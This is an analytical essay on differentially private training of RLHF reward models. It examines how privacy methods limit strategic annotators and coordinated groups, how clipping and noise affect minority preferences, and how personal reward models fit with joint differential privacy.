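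Hiring many honest annotators doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a million annotators judge the same pair at ε = 0.1, and 1% of them prefer B but always send A. The random error in A's estimated share has a standard deviation of one percentage point, but the dishonest annotators raise the estimate by 10.5 points. They raise A's share of the recorded judgements by only about half a point, so the developer is unlikely to notice.

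The developer can prevent this by collecting the true judgements and reversing some of them itself. But once it has the true judgements, it can use a central method, which needs much less data. So if its only aim is to discourage strategic behaviour, the developer has little reason to randomise locally.

PrivDPO falls between the central and local models. The developer sees the true judgements and draws the random numbers, so annotators can't skip the noise. But PrivDPO still adds separate noise for every comparison, so it loses roughly as much accuracy as the local model. It does avoid the separate gradients that make DP-SGD impractical for very large models.

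### Many comparisons from one annotator

All these methods set ε for a single comparison, so an annotator who supplies m comparisons can have up to m times the influence that ε allows for one. With 100 comparisons at ε = 0.1, her total ε is 10 by simple addition. Teku and colleagues point out that advanced composition gives a lower total, which here is about 6.3 with δ at one in a million. Even then, she could gain more than 99% of the utility scale under the theorem's bound.

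The developer would have to set ε = 0.001 for each comparison to bring her total down to 0.1 by simple addition. Randomised response would then keep 50.025% of the judgements, and about four million comparisons would provide as much information as one ordinary comparison. The central model would lose less accuracy but would still need far more data than at ε = 0.1. With d = 100 and the constants left out, the extra error from privacy would equal the ordinary error at 100 million comparisons, instead of 10,000.

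## What does it cost to limit the influence of everything one annotator says?

A strategic annotator can slant all her judgements in the same direction, so the developer has to limit their combined effect. The developer can do this by dividing ε equally among her m comparisons, but with randomised response this division wastes most of the data.

Suppose ε = 1 and each of 1,000 annotators makes 100 comparisons. Splitting ε equally gives each comparison a parameter of 0.01, so the program reverses it with probability 1/(1 + e^0.01), or about 0.4975, which is almost a fair coin toss. By the formula of Wu and colleagues, the 100,000 randomised comparisons are worth about 2.5 ordinary ones. If the developer instead kept one comparison from each annotator and discarded the other 99, each remaining comparison could have the full ε of 1, and the 1,000 comparisons would be worth about 214.

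Zhang and colleagues derive the general rate. They measure error as the distance between the estimated weights of a linear reward model and the true ones. For large m, their bound on the error of randomised response is of order

d√m / (√n · ε)

so it gets worse as each annotator contributes more. At m = 1, their bound matches the nearly optimal rate that Chowdhury and colleagues found for single comparisons.

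Part of the problem is that this guarantee has no δ. If the developer accepts a δ of one in a million, advanced composition allows each judgement an ε of about 0.018 instead of 0.01, and the 100,000 comparisons provide about as much information as eight ordinary ones. The error then levels off as m grows, but one comparison from each annotator would still be better than 100.

### Treating an annotator as one contribution

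A developer who holds the true judgements can combine each annotator's comparisons before limiting them. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested a version of DP-SGD that works this way. At each training step, the developer:

1. draws a random batch of annotators;
2. averages the gradients of several comparisons from each of them;
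3. shortens any average longer than a fixed limit C to length C;
4. averages the results over the batch and adds noise in proportion to C.

Suppose the reward model has a single feature, formality, and one response in every pair is one unit more formal than the other. If the model gives each response an even chance of being chosen, picking the more formal one pushes the weight up by 0.5, and picking the other pushes it down by 0.5. An annotator who picks the more formal response six times out of ten pushes the weight up by 0.1 on average. An annotator who always picks it has an average of 0.5, which the developer reduces to 0.2 if the limit C is 0.2. The limit is the same whether she makes ten comparisons or a thousand. She still has twice the influence of the first annotator, whose judgements partly cancel out.

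Zhang and colleagues' method, AUP-RLHF, aims to add less noise by using a technique from *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Asi and Liu, 2023). If the annotators' average gradients are close together, the developer can scale the noise to the distance between them instead of to C. Averages vary less than single judgements, and if all annotators have the same preferences, the distance shrinks like 1/√m. With m = 100 comparisons each, the noise can be about a tenth as large.

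The developer first chooses a distance τ and tests whether the annotators' averages in the batch are close enough together. For each annotator, the program counts how many averages in the batch lie within τ of hers. The mean of these counts has to reach 80% of the batch size, with some noise added to the test. If it doesn't, training stops.

If the batch passes, the program removes outliers. An annotator stays if at least two thirds of the batch lies within 2τ of her average, and she is dropped if less than half does. Between those thresholds, her chance of staying rises from 0 to 1. In a batch of 60, for example, an annotator with 35 averages within 2τ of hers stays with probability 1/2. A sharp cut-off could let one annotator decide whether many others stay. Asi and Liu prove that, with the gradual rise, replacing an annotator changes the probabilities by at most 2 in total. The program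 then averages the remaining gradients and adds noise in proportion to τ.

An annotator whose lies put her average far from everyone else's has no influence on that step. But she can keep her influence by lying less blatantly, so that her average stays in range.

### How much error remains

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues say that the error of AUP-RLHF is at most of order

d√d / (√m · n · ε)

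They also prove that no method with an annotator-level guarantee can get below an error of order

d/√(nm) + √d / (√m · n · ε)

in the worst case. These two claims conflict. With d = 100, ε = 1 and 10,000 annotators who make 100 comparisons each, the first formula gives 0.01 and the second gives 0.1, so the method would beat a limit that no method can beat.

The first formula leaves out the ordinary error, which comes from the randomness in the judgements and would exist without any privacy. The paper's theorem about AUP-RLHF includes it. With the paper's assumption about how the features vary, the full upper bound is

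d/√(nm) + d√d / (√m · n · ε)

The first term equals the first term of the lower bound, and the second is d times larger than the lower bound's second term. The table compares the formulas for 10,000 annotators, d = 100 and ε = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Comparisons per annotator | Randomised response | AUP-RLHF | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
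| 100 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

With AUP-RLHF, extra comparisons reduce the error, as they would without privacy. The part of the error due to privacy equals the ordinary part when the number of annotators, n, is d/ε², however many comparisons, m, each one makes. At ε = 0.1, a lie can gain an annotator at most 0.05 of her utility scale, and with d = 100 the formula gives 10,000 annotators. If each makes 100 comparisons, that is a million comparisons in total. Dividing ε among the comparisons would require 100 million, by a similar estimate.

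One of the missing logarithms multiplies the privacy term by more than 30 when δ is one in a million. Including it raises the required number of annotators from 10,000 to about 16 million. Such factors often come from the method of proof and may overstate the real error, so a developer can't determine from the theory whether ε = 0.1 is practical.

For a fixed total number of comparisons, the privacy term grows like √m, where m is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, so it is better to have many annotators who make a few comparisons each than a few who make many.

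### When annotators disagree

Asi and Liu assume that everyone's data come from the same distribution. For annotators, this means they share the same preferences and differ only by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard preference model makes the same assumption, and that ignoring real differences between annotators can bias the reward model.

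In AUP-RLHF, the assumption that annotators are alike also determines how much noise is necessary. If two annotators really disagree about formality, their average gradients stay apart however many comparisons they make. If everyone's averages stayed as far apart as single gradients, the noise would no longer shrink as m grows. In the example with ε = 0.1, the developer would then need a million annotators instead of 10,000, and 100 million comparisons. Dividing ε among the comparisons would require just as many, so the entire saving depends on annotators being alike.

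Disagreement can also stop training. Suppose 88 annotators in a batch of 100 have nearly identical averages, while the other 12 agree with one another but are more than τ away from the majority. The mean count is (88 × 88 + 12 × 12)/100, or about 79, which is below the threshold of 80. The developer can avoid this by choosing a larger τ, but that requires more noise.

Chua and colleagues used emails and book summaries to test whether people's average gradients are close enough together. For most settings, Asi and Liu's technique needed less noise than ordinary per-person clipping only if τ was below a tenth of C, but τ was about as large as C in both datasets. The datasets contained texts rather than comparisons, and gradients from a reward model might be closer together, especially if training changes only a few of its weights.

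### Experiments with sentiment and summaries

Zhang and colleagues found less noise with AUP-RLHF than with per-annotator clipping in an experiment on summaries of Reddit posts. With 50 comparisons per annotator, their measure of noise at ε = 3 was 0.46 for AUP-RLHF and 1.18 for clipping. At ε = 8, it was 0.19 and 0.75. At ε = 1, the two methods were about equal, at 2.43 for AUP-RLHF and 2.40 for clipping.

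They trained only the last layer of each reward model, then used the reward models to train two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. The first task was to write positive film reviews, with ten comparisons from each of 2,500 annotators. Among policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, those trained with AUP-RLHF scored higher than those trained with randomised response, per-annotator clipping or a method based on capped contributions. They report these scores only in graphs.

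In the summarisation task, 1,800 annotators each made 50 comparisons. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's summaries with the starting model's. Gemma-2-2B trained with AUP-RLHF won 39% of the time at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. All four private methods stayed below 50% at ε = 3, so training with that guarantee made the summaries worse.

| ε | Limit on one annotator's gain | Win rate of AUP-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
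| 3 | 0.91 | 39% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 63% |

So training helped only at a value of ε where the incentive theorem promises almost nothing.

The noisy closeness test may have contributed to the poor result at ε = 3. With batches of 50 annotators, the mean count can't exceed 50, and the threshold is 40. At ε = 3, the noise in the published version of the test would stop training early in about four out of five runs over the summarisation experiment's 180 steps, even if all annotators agreed perfectly. At ε = 8, it would do so in fewer than one run in a hundred. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often training stopped or which τ they used.

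The annotators in these experiments may also have been more alike than real ones. Every annotator has exactly the same number of comparisons, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues split existing datasets into equal groups instead of tracking who judged what. If they split the data at random, it satisfied the method's main assumption by construction.

### Capping what each person contributes

A developer can also keep a training method whose guarantee covers single comparisons and limit how many comparisons each annotator supplies. If nobody supplies more than five, the privacy parameter for an annotator is at most five times the parameter for a comparison. This approach is called group privacy because it extends the guarantee to a group of comparisons.

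Without a cap, the protection can vary widely between people. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had two messages in the training data and the most prolific had 5,049. If ε is 0.1 per message, simple addition gives a total of 0.2 for the median sender and about 505 for the most prolific.

Chua and colleagues compared capping with per-person clipping by training GPT-2, an older 125-million-parameter model, on these emails. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely next words or word fragments.

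| ε | Limit on one person's gain | Perplexity with capping | Perplexity with per-person clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 35.3 | 35.1 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 33.5 | 33.4 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 28.5 | 28.3 |

Without noise, the same two methods reached about 19.5 and 18.6. Limiting each sender's influence therefore hurt performance much more than choosing the worse method did. On the book summaries, where each book counted as one person, the methods differed by at most 0.12.

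With randomly chosen emails, the best of three caps was five emails per sender at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 8. A higher cap gives the model more varied data but requires more noise. With per-person clipping, using more emails from each sender doesn't increase the noise, because the developer averages them first.

Later work suggests that neither method is always better. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, summarises experiments by Charles and colleagues in which per-person clipping often did better for the same amount of computation. Its advantage was largest when people's data differed a lot, ε was small and computing power was plentiful. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, cites experiments in which sampling individual examples did better when people contributed few examples or computing power was scarce. A developer with thousands of very different annotators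 and a small ε would therefore probably prefer per-annotator clipping.

*Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) combines the two ideas in its procedure for the Enron data, which averages a limited number of emails from each sampled sender and then clips the average.

According to *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026), many practitioners apply the strictest possible cap, keeping one randomly chosen record per person, and this biases the data. If the most active annotators specialise in medical questions, for example, a cap of one would remove most of the medical comparisons. The paper also describes keeping several records per person and calculating the privacy guarantee for all of them together from the details of the training method, because multiplying ε by the number of records usually overstates the privacy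 loss.

Results from a related kind of training suggest that a small ε need not ruin a language model. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems and used a program to check its answers. They combined the gradients of all the responses to each problem and clipped the result once, much as per-annotator clipping combines one person's comparisons. At ε = 8, the reward signal improved accuracy on a standard maths test by 2.65 percentage points. Using the noise level for ε = 1 lowered accuracy by 0.57 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

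This guarantee covers only one problem, though, and gets weaker for a person who supplies several. The experiment also used a program rather than annotators to check answers, and a program gives a more consistent signal than people who disagree about taste.

### Who counts as one annotator?

These methods all require knowing which comparisons come from the same person. *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026), a paper about privacy in text data, points out that one person may control several accounts, which can be difficult to link. Someone with two accounts counts as a coalition of two, so at ε = 1 the limit on her gain rises from 0.46 to 0.76.

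Per-annotator clipping gives an annotator a new reason to open more accounts. Her 100 comparisons count as one average of length at most C if she submits them from one account, but as ten such averages if she spreads them over ten accounts. She would gain nothing by splitting them up under a method that limits each comparison separately.

A developer can check paid annotators' identities more easily than those of people who click a thumbs-up button. But many paid annotators may work for the same contractor, which could tell them all how to judge. To guard against this, the developer would have to treat each contractor as one annotator. Asi and Liu's technique needs more than 1/ε participants, and constant and logarithmic factors raise that number further, so at ε = 0.1 the developer would need well over ten contractors.

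A comparison can also involve more than one person, as when one user writes a prompt and an annotator judges the responses. Clipping the annotator's average does not limit the influence of the prompt writer, whose prompts may appear in many annotators' comparisons. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for such data. It processes a large dataset in parallel and keeps a record only if all the people it belongs to remain within their limits. The developer could then apply group privacy to everyone, including those who only write prompts.

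### Annotators who also choose the prompts

Label privacy does not limit what a user can gain by choosing what to ask. Against the attacker in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, a label-private method would limit how much the result depends on whether the attacker upvotes or downvotes the false claims, but not how much it depends on whether the dataset contains 100 conversations about an invented animal or none.

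Cho and Sun recommend protecting the whole record when the person at risk is the end user. Randomised response and PrivDPO can't do this, but per-annotator clipping can, because it limits the annotator's average gradient whatever she wrote or chose.

Zhang and colleagues present AUP-RLHF as a label-private method, but the argument from Asi and Liu covers a change in everything one person contributed. The argument should therefore also apply to users who write their own prompts, as long as nobody else judges responses to those prompts.

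### From guarantees to practice

None of these experiments measures how much a strategic annotator can gain. Zhang and colleagues compared the quality of reviews and summaries, and Chua and colleagues compared perplexities, but neither paper includes a participant who lies to get a model she prefers.

A direct test would give one annotator a private reward function, train the system repeatedly with her honest judgements and repeatedly with her best lie, and compare her average utility in the two cases. The test would need many runs because private training is random. If her utility varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting a gain of 0.05 at two standard errors would take about 32 runs of each kind. The developer would also have to search for her best lie, since a weak one would make the method look safer than it is.

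These papers also don't name a developer that trains a reward model on human feedback with an annotator-level guarantee. A company could do this without announcing it, but the available tools make it inconvenient. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, none of the well-known libraries for private training had built-in per-person clipping at the end of 2025. A developer has to track which annotator gave each piece of feedback through the whole data pipeline and change how the program forms batches and clips gradients.

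Research on private feedback has also concentrated on protecting single comparisons. PrivDPO, by Jiang and colleagues, protects one comparison at a time. Zhao and colleagues reviewed private training methods in October 2026 and cited only one paper that makes a reward model private at the level of a whole user.

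## What happens to preferences that only a minority holds?

An annotator-level guarantee limits the influence of honest people with an unusual preference as strictly as it limits that of liars. Suppose 1,000 annotators judge how an assistant formats its answers. Most like tables, but some use screen readers, which read a table aloud cell by cell, and prefer plain text. If a competitor paid sighted annotators to claim the same preference, to make the assistant less popular, the same limit would apply to both groups.

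### How many people it takes

Suppose the assistant would offer plain text with probability 0.05 if nobody asked for it, and k screen-reader users want to raise this to 0.9. Together, k people can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^(kε), so they need

0.05 · e^(kε) ≥ 0.9, which means k ≥ ln(18)/ε

This is at least 29 people at ε = 0.1 and three at ε = 1.

The real minimum is somewhat higher, because privacy also limits how fast the probability of failure can fall. Each person can multiply the chance of success by at most e^ε and divide the chance of failure by at most e^ε. The limit on success is stricter when the probability of success is below one half, and raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 takes ln(10)/ε people. Above one half, the limit on failure is stricter, and cutting the chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.1 takes another ln(5)/ε people. The total is ln(50)/ε, or 40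 people at ε = 0.1 and four at ε = 1. With 29 people at ε = 0.1, the probability of success can't exceed 72%.

A simple procedure reaches this minimum. The developer counts the annotators who want plain text, adds a random number to the count, and offers plain text if the result is above 23. At ε = 0.1, the probability of offering plain text is about 5% if no annotators want it and 91% if 40 do.

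The threshold is a number of people, so it doesn't grow with the dataset. Forty people are 40% of a group of 100 but only 0.004% of a million. The guarantee therefore allows a large developer to use a small ε and still respond to quite rare preferences.

Reaching the threshold doesn't ensure success, though. If the developer uses the exponential mechanism to pick one format for everyone, and 40 annotators vote for plain text while 960 vote for tables, plain text has almost no chance of being chosen at ε = 0.1.

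At ε = 8, one person would be enough to meet the threshold, so if a minority does badly in a model trained at that level, the guarantee itself can't be the reason. The developer has to look at how the training method achieves the guarantee and combines people's judgements.

### A majority can override a minority without any privacy

If 950 annotators choose a table and 50 choose plain text, an ordinary reward model scores the table higher by ln(950/50), about 2.9. A policy that always picks the higher-scoring response then gives everyone tables. This happens even without clipping or noise, because pooling all the comparisons amounts to a Borda count across all annotators.

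Annotators disagree along group lines. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 online workers whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep another that differed only in the group it mentioned, such as a different religion. Many of the comments were toxic. The workers' answers varied with age, education and politics. For example, the odds of accepting unequal treatment were 21% lower among people with only a high school education than among people with a bachelor's degree.

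Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict these answers. They combined one classifier per demographic group, giving each group equal weight, and this worked better for people who belonged to several groups than a single classifier that weighted every answer equally. But a classifier trained on one group's answers usually didn't predict that group better than the other groups' classifiers did. Giving each group its own reward model may therefore help less than expected.

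Minority views can also disappear before training starts. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained language models on the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about beliefs and values. In their main experiment, they first reduced all the answers to each question to a single number, such as the median. If 70% of respondents choose 1 on a four-point scale and 30% choose 4, the median is 1, and the training data contains no record of the 30% who chose 4.

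Qi and colleagues then protected this single number. With randomised response at ε = 16, a nine-billion-parameter model had an average error of 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.092 without privacy. With DP-SGD, the error never fell below 0.145, even with ε above 500. Randomised response's good result is unsurprising, since even at ε = 9, with four options, it would change fewer than one of the 1,500 training answers on average. We also can't learn anything about minorities from this result, because the model only had to predict the median.

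In a second test, Qi and colleagues trained on sampled individual answers from surveys in different countries, so the less popular answers stayed in the data. They scored how closely the model's distribution of answers matched the human one, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.69 before training and 0.84 after training without privacy. With randomised response, it was 0.75 at ε = 1 and 0.84 at ε = 5.

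With a large ε, the trained models put too much probability on one answer, averaging 75% where the target was 58%. Under strong privacy, they put less than 51% on it. This leaves more probability for other answers, but it doesn't represent minorities better, because randomised response spreads the probability evenly. With four options, an answer that nobody gives gains more from the noise than one that 20% of people give. Qi and colleagues don't report separate results for minority groups.

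### Clipping makes a minority look smaller

Clipping, which shortens long gradients to a fixed limit, affects people who disagree with the model more than people who agree with it. Suppose the reward model predicts a 95% chance that an annotator will choose a table over plain text. If she chooses the table, her judgement changes the model only slightly, with a gradient of length 0.05, but if she chooses plain text, the gradient has length 0.95.

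Without clipping, the model's prediction stabilizes when the gradients from the two groups cancel. At a prediction of 95%, the 50 annotators who want plain text contribute a total gradient of 50 × 0.95 = 47.5, and the other 950 contribute 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 in the opposite direction. The model therefore settles on 95%, which is correct because 950 of the 1,000 annotators hold the majority preference.

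With a clipping limit of 0.2, the 50 annotators can pull with a total force of at most 10. The two sides now balance when each of the other 950 pulls with 10/950, or about 0.01. The reward model then predicts that only 1% of people choose plain text, although 5% do. The same limit would make a 40% minority look like a 13% one. For the 5% minority, the score difference grows from 2.9 to 4.5, so a plain-text answer that is three points better in other ways now loses, although it would have won without clipping.

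The developer could avoid this distortion by raising the clipping limit to 1, but would then have to add five times as much noise. Removing outliers is worse for the minority than clipping. Zhang and colleagues' method drops annotators whose average gradient is far from most of the batch, so the 50 could lose all their influence.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found an early example of unequal accuracy losses. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits after reducing the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500.

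| Training method | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise (ε = 6.2) | 77% |

Accuracy on the digit 2, which was not rare, fell only from 99% to 98%. With clipping alone, the shortened gradients of the 8s still point in a consistent direction, so their effect adds up over time. With noise alone, the gradients are long enough to outweigh the noise. When the developer uses both, the noise is about as large as the shortened gradients and largely obscures them. At the end of training, the average gradient for the 8s was still about 110 times the clipping limit, so the model was far from having learned them.

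With only 50 images of 8s, the private model couldn't learn the digit at any ε below 10. The privacy guarantee itself would not have prevented the model from learning it at ε = 6.2, since even one image could in principle make a large difference at that level.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw similar effects in text. They trained a model to tell positive from negative tweets, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Privacy reduced accuracy much more for the smaller group, at both ε = 3.9 and ε = 9.0. But they had made the task easier by adding an emoji that revealed the sentiment of 90% of the tweets, so the size of the loss may not carry over to ordinary text.

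Their experiment with 80,000 Reddit users is closer to annotator-level training, because it clipped each person's whole contribution. The private model predicted the next word less accurately for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, and much more accurately for people with very small ones. It had learned mainly the most common words. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the difference.

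Being rare doesn't always lead to a large loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's model recognised reptiles well with and without privacy, though they were relatively rare in its set of nature photographs. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) warns that people often wrongly blame such losses on unbalanced data alone. In the reward model, the length of an annotator's gradient depends on how strongly she disagrees with the current prediction, so two groups of equal size can have gradients of different lengths.

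### Preferences with only one or two holders

Some preferences have too few holders to reach the threshold at any small ε. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, shows why this can reduce accuracy. In his model, the data come from many subgroups, a large number of them rare, so a learning method can get close to the best possible accuracy only if it memorises individual labels. For example, if only one annotator has judged answers about a rare illness, the best guess about the next such question may be to copy her judgement.

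Differential privacy rules out this kind of copying. If two answers are equally likely to be right and the method receives one correct judgement, it can pick the right answer at most 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 73% at ε = 1.

Sanyal, Hu and Yang state in *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) that for ε below 1.11, there are datasets on which an accurate private method has an overall error rate of at most 2.5% but an error rate on rare subgroups that is at least 50 percentage points higher. These subgroups make up so little of the data that their errors barely affect the overall rate.

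This theorem assumes that the method never makes a mistake about a subgroup that appears at least twice. No method with the stated privacy can meet that assumption exactly if two answers are possible. Changing two people's answers can raise the probability of a result from 0 to at most about 4%, so the method can't always give the right answer in both cases. Sanyal and colleagues also prove a more general theorem that allows some mistakes, and the basic problem remains. They also show that a very private method can treat groups equally by being less accurate for everyone, with a coin toss as the extreme case.

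### Can a minority organise?

People with a shared interest can coordinate what they submit. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested how privacy affects such efforts. In one experiment, a group inserted a small dash after every 20 words in their CVs and labelled these CVs with a particular skill, to get the trained classifier to assign that skill to any CV with the dashes. The researchers ran similar tests with handwritten digits, photographs and bank records, at values of ε from 1 to 15.

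In all four datasets, nearly complete success required a larger group when ε was smaller. The experiments are stronger evidence of this than the theory, which shows that a smaller ε reduces the success that can be guaranteed but doesn't prove that it reduces actual success. At ε = 1, the privacy guarantee alone would allow seven examples to raise the chance of a result from 5% to 99%, so clipping and noise probably determined how large the groups had to be.

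The privacy that provides this resistance also makes the company's model less accurate. In the photograph test, accuracy was 86% without privacy, 61% at ε = 15 and 44% at ε = 1. Solanki and colleagues conclude that a company can't rely on privacy to stop a determined group without making its model uncompetitive. They raise the possibility that companies will use privacy as a pretext for weakening organised users, but found no specific evidence of this.

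The same noise hinders a company that runs a thousand fake accounts. Solanki and colleagues didn't test reward models and leave open whether a group has more influence through preference data or through other training data.

### When equal limits help a minority

Limiting every annotator to the same total influence can benefit minorities. Suppose the 50 screen-reader users make ten comparisons each, and one annotator who loves tables makes 5,000. If the developer weights all comparisons equally, that annotator outweighs the 50 by ten to one. With the limit, the 50 can outweigh him by 50 to one.

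Lerner and colleagues point out that an earlier dataset of fairness judgements let people label as many pairs as they liked, so a few active annotators may have supplied most of the labels. In their own study, they gave each person 20 pairs to label.

The privacy guarantee also protects what a minority has already gained. If the assistant offers plain text with probability 0.9, a hostile company needs at least 40 annotators to lower that to 0.05 at ε = 0.1. This protection is particularly useful for preferences that most people neither share nor oppose, since few honest judgements would offset the company's lies.

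Equal limits on each person's influence don't protect a minority from an honest majority, because 950 people still outweigh 50. Fioretto and colleagues describe two views of fairness that explain why researchers disagree about whether privacy helps. One is that similar individuals should be treated similarly, and differential privacy can be seen as a special case of this. The other is that a model should work equally well for different groups, and privacy often makes its performance less equal.

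### Recruiting more annotators from the minority

The developer can reach the threshold by recruiting more people who share the minority's preference. If only 20 annotators use screen readers, asking each of them for more comparisons shows more clearly what they want but doesn't raise the limit on their influence. Recruiting another 20 screen reader users raises that limit and brings the group to the threshold of 40. The cost is modest for a large developer because the threshold doesn't grow with the total number of annotators.

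Recruiting people is much less effective when feedback is pooled. To win a majority vote against 950 people who prefer tables, the developer would need more than 950 who prefer plain text. Recruiting works better on questions where most people have no strong opinion, such as how to describe an image to someone who can't see it, or when the developer counts requests for an optional feature, as in the earlier example.

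A developer who recruits by group also has to verify membership. Otherwise, a company that wants to influence the model can send people who pretend to belong.

### Training for the worst-served group

Group-robust training concentrates on the group that the model currently serves worst, instead of maximising average performance. Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022) combined it with DP-SGD on five datasets in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*. The table shows the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups for three of the datasets. The units differ between datasets, but a smaller gap is always better.

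| Task | Training | Gap without privacy | Gap at ε ≈ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | Ordinary | 0.556 | 0.770 |
| Hair colour in photographs | Group-robust | 0.514 | 0.056 |
| Topics of blog posts | Ordinary | 0.108 | 0.136 |
| Topics of blog posts | Group-robust | 0.078 | 0.077 |
| Share price swings | Ordinary | 0.302 | 0.573 |
| Share price swings | Group-robust | 0.221 | 0.421 |

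Blond men were the smallest group in the photographs, with 1,387 of about 163,000 images. Privacy widened the gap under ordinary training and almost closed it under group-robust training. Overall accuracy fell from 95% to 93% with ordinary training and from 95% to 87% with group-robust training.

Hansen and colleagues report that privacy made group-robust training fairer on four of the five datasets, all except share prices. That count overstates the result, because the change for blog posts is far smaller than the variation between training runs. On American product reviews, the overall score under group-robust training fell from 0.90 to 0.34, and a smaller gap between groups is little use if the model performs badly for all of them.

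Hansen and colleagues' explanation is that noise stops the model from memorising its training data, so its errors stay visible during training. Without noise, a large model can fit nearly every training example, so no group looks badly served and the group-robust method has nothing to correct. If this is right, the developer could get the same benefit without privacy by preventing memorisation in other ways. Earlier research that they cite found that group-robust training needs such measures to work well.

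Giving a minority extra weight can also undermine the limit on each annotator's influence. Suppose the developer multiplies the clipped gradients of the 50 screen-reader users by 19, so that together they count as much as the other 950. If the noise stays the same, the privacy parameter of each of the 50 rises from 0.1 to about 1.9, and the bound on what one of them can gain by lying rises from 0.05 to 0.74. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that the usual privacy calculation doesn't hold with such weights. The developer could apply the weights before clipping, but then clipping would remove much of their effect. Weighting also gives every strategic annotator a reason to claim that she uses a screen reader.

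### A separate model for each person

The conflict between stopping liars and serving minorities arises partly because everyone shares one model. If each user has her own reward model, her judgements can change it a lot while hardly changing anyone else's.

Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, introduced a version of privacy that suits this arrangement, called joint differential privacy. Let M₋ᵢ(D) stand for the results that everyone except person i receives when the data are D. If D and D′ differ only in person i's data, then for every set S of possible results,

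Pr[M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ S]

This must hold for every person i. Unlike the formula for ordinary differential privacy, this one leaves out person i's own result. Pai and Roth illustrate why this is useful with a navigation service that gives each driver a route. Under ordinary differential privacy, a driver's route could hardly depend on her destination, so the service would be useless. Joint differential privacy lets her route depend fully on her destination, as long as the other drivers' routes hardly do.

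A developer could build personal reward models by training a shared reward model with an annotator-level differential privacy guarantee, then adjusting a copy for each user with that user's own comparisons. Each user's judgements affect other people's models only through the shared model, so the whole procedure satisfies joint differential privacy with the same ε, even if the developer adds no noise when adjusting the copies.

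Suppose the shared model predicts that people choose tables 95% of the time, and the developer counts this prediction as ten judgements, 9.5 for tables and 0.5 for plain text. If a screen-reader user then chooses plain text ten times, her total is 10.5 for plain text and 9.5 for tables. Her model now predicts that she is more likely to choose plain text, even if nobody else prefers it.

### What joint privacy does to incentives

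Joint differential privacy doesn't by itself remove the incentive to lie. Suppose a developer gave each user the opposite of what she asked for. No user's report would affect anyone else's model, so the procedure would satisfy joint differential privacy perfectly, but every user would do better by lying. To encourage honest reports, the developer also has to give each user a result that suits the preferences she reports.

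An example from Kearns and colleagues shows that suiting people's reported preferences isn't enough either. Each person in a group is going to either the beach or the mountains, and wants company as well as her favourite place. A mountain lover gets 10 if everyone goes to the mountains and 5 if everyone goes to the beach, and a beach lover gets the reverse. An organiser sends everyone to the beach if beach lovers are in the minority, and to the mountains otherwise. Nobody wants to go somewhere else alone, so the advice suits each person once the others follow it.

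Suppose there are 51 mountain lovers and 50 beach lovers, and the organiser sends everyone to the beach. If one mountain lover claims to prefer the beach, the organiser sends everyone to the mountains instead, and her utility rises from 5 to 10. She gains by lying because her report changes what 100 other people do, which joint differential privacy would prevent.

When both conditions hold, we can bound the gain from lying. Suppose an honest user's own model is always within α of the best one for her, given the models that others have. Lying can improve her own model by at most α. It can also change other people's models, but joint privacy limits what she gains from that to the tight bound derived earlier. With utilities between 0 and 1, her total gain is therefore at most

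α + (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 0.1 and α = 0.02, this is 0.07.

Kearns and colleagues prove a related result for games with many players, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player. Their players can refuse to take part but can't lie to the mediator. Pai and Roth describe a version that also covers lies, with a bound of 2ε + α, if the other players are honest and follow the recommendations. Neither paper deals with reward models, so the two-step design is an extrapolation from their work.

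A model fitted to a user's own judgements also gives her a reason to answer honestly, but paid annotators who never use the assistant don't have this incentive. A company that wants to promote its products to other people can still do so only through the shared model, where ε limits its influence.

A new user starts with the shared model, which is biased towards the majority. Her adjusted model may also be inaccurate if she has made only a few comparisons, which makes α larger.

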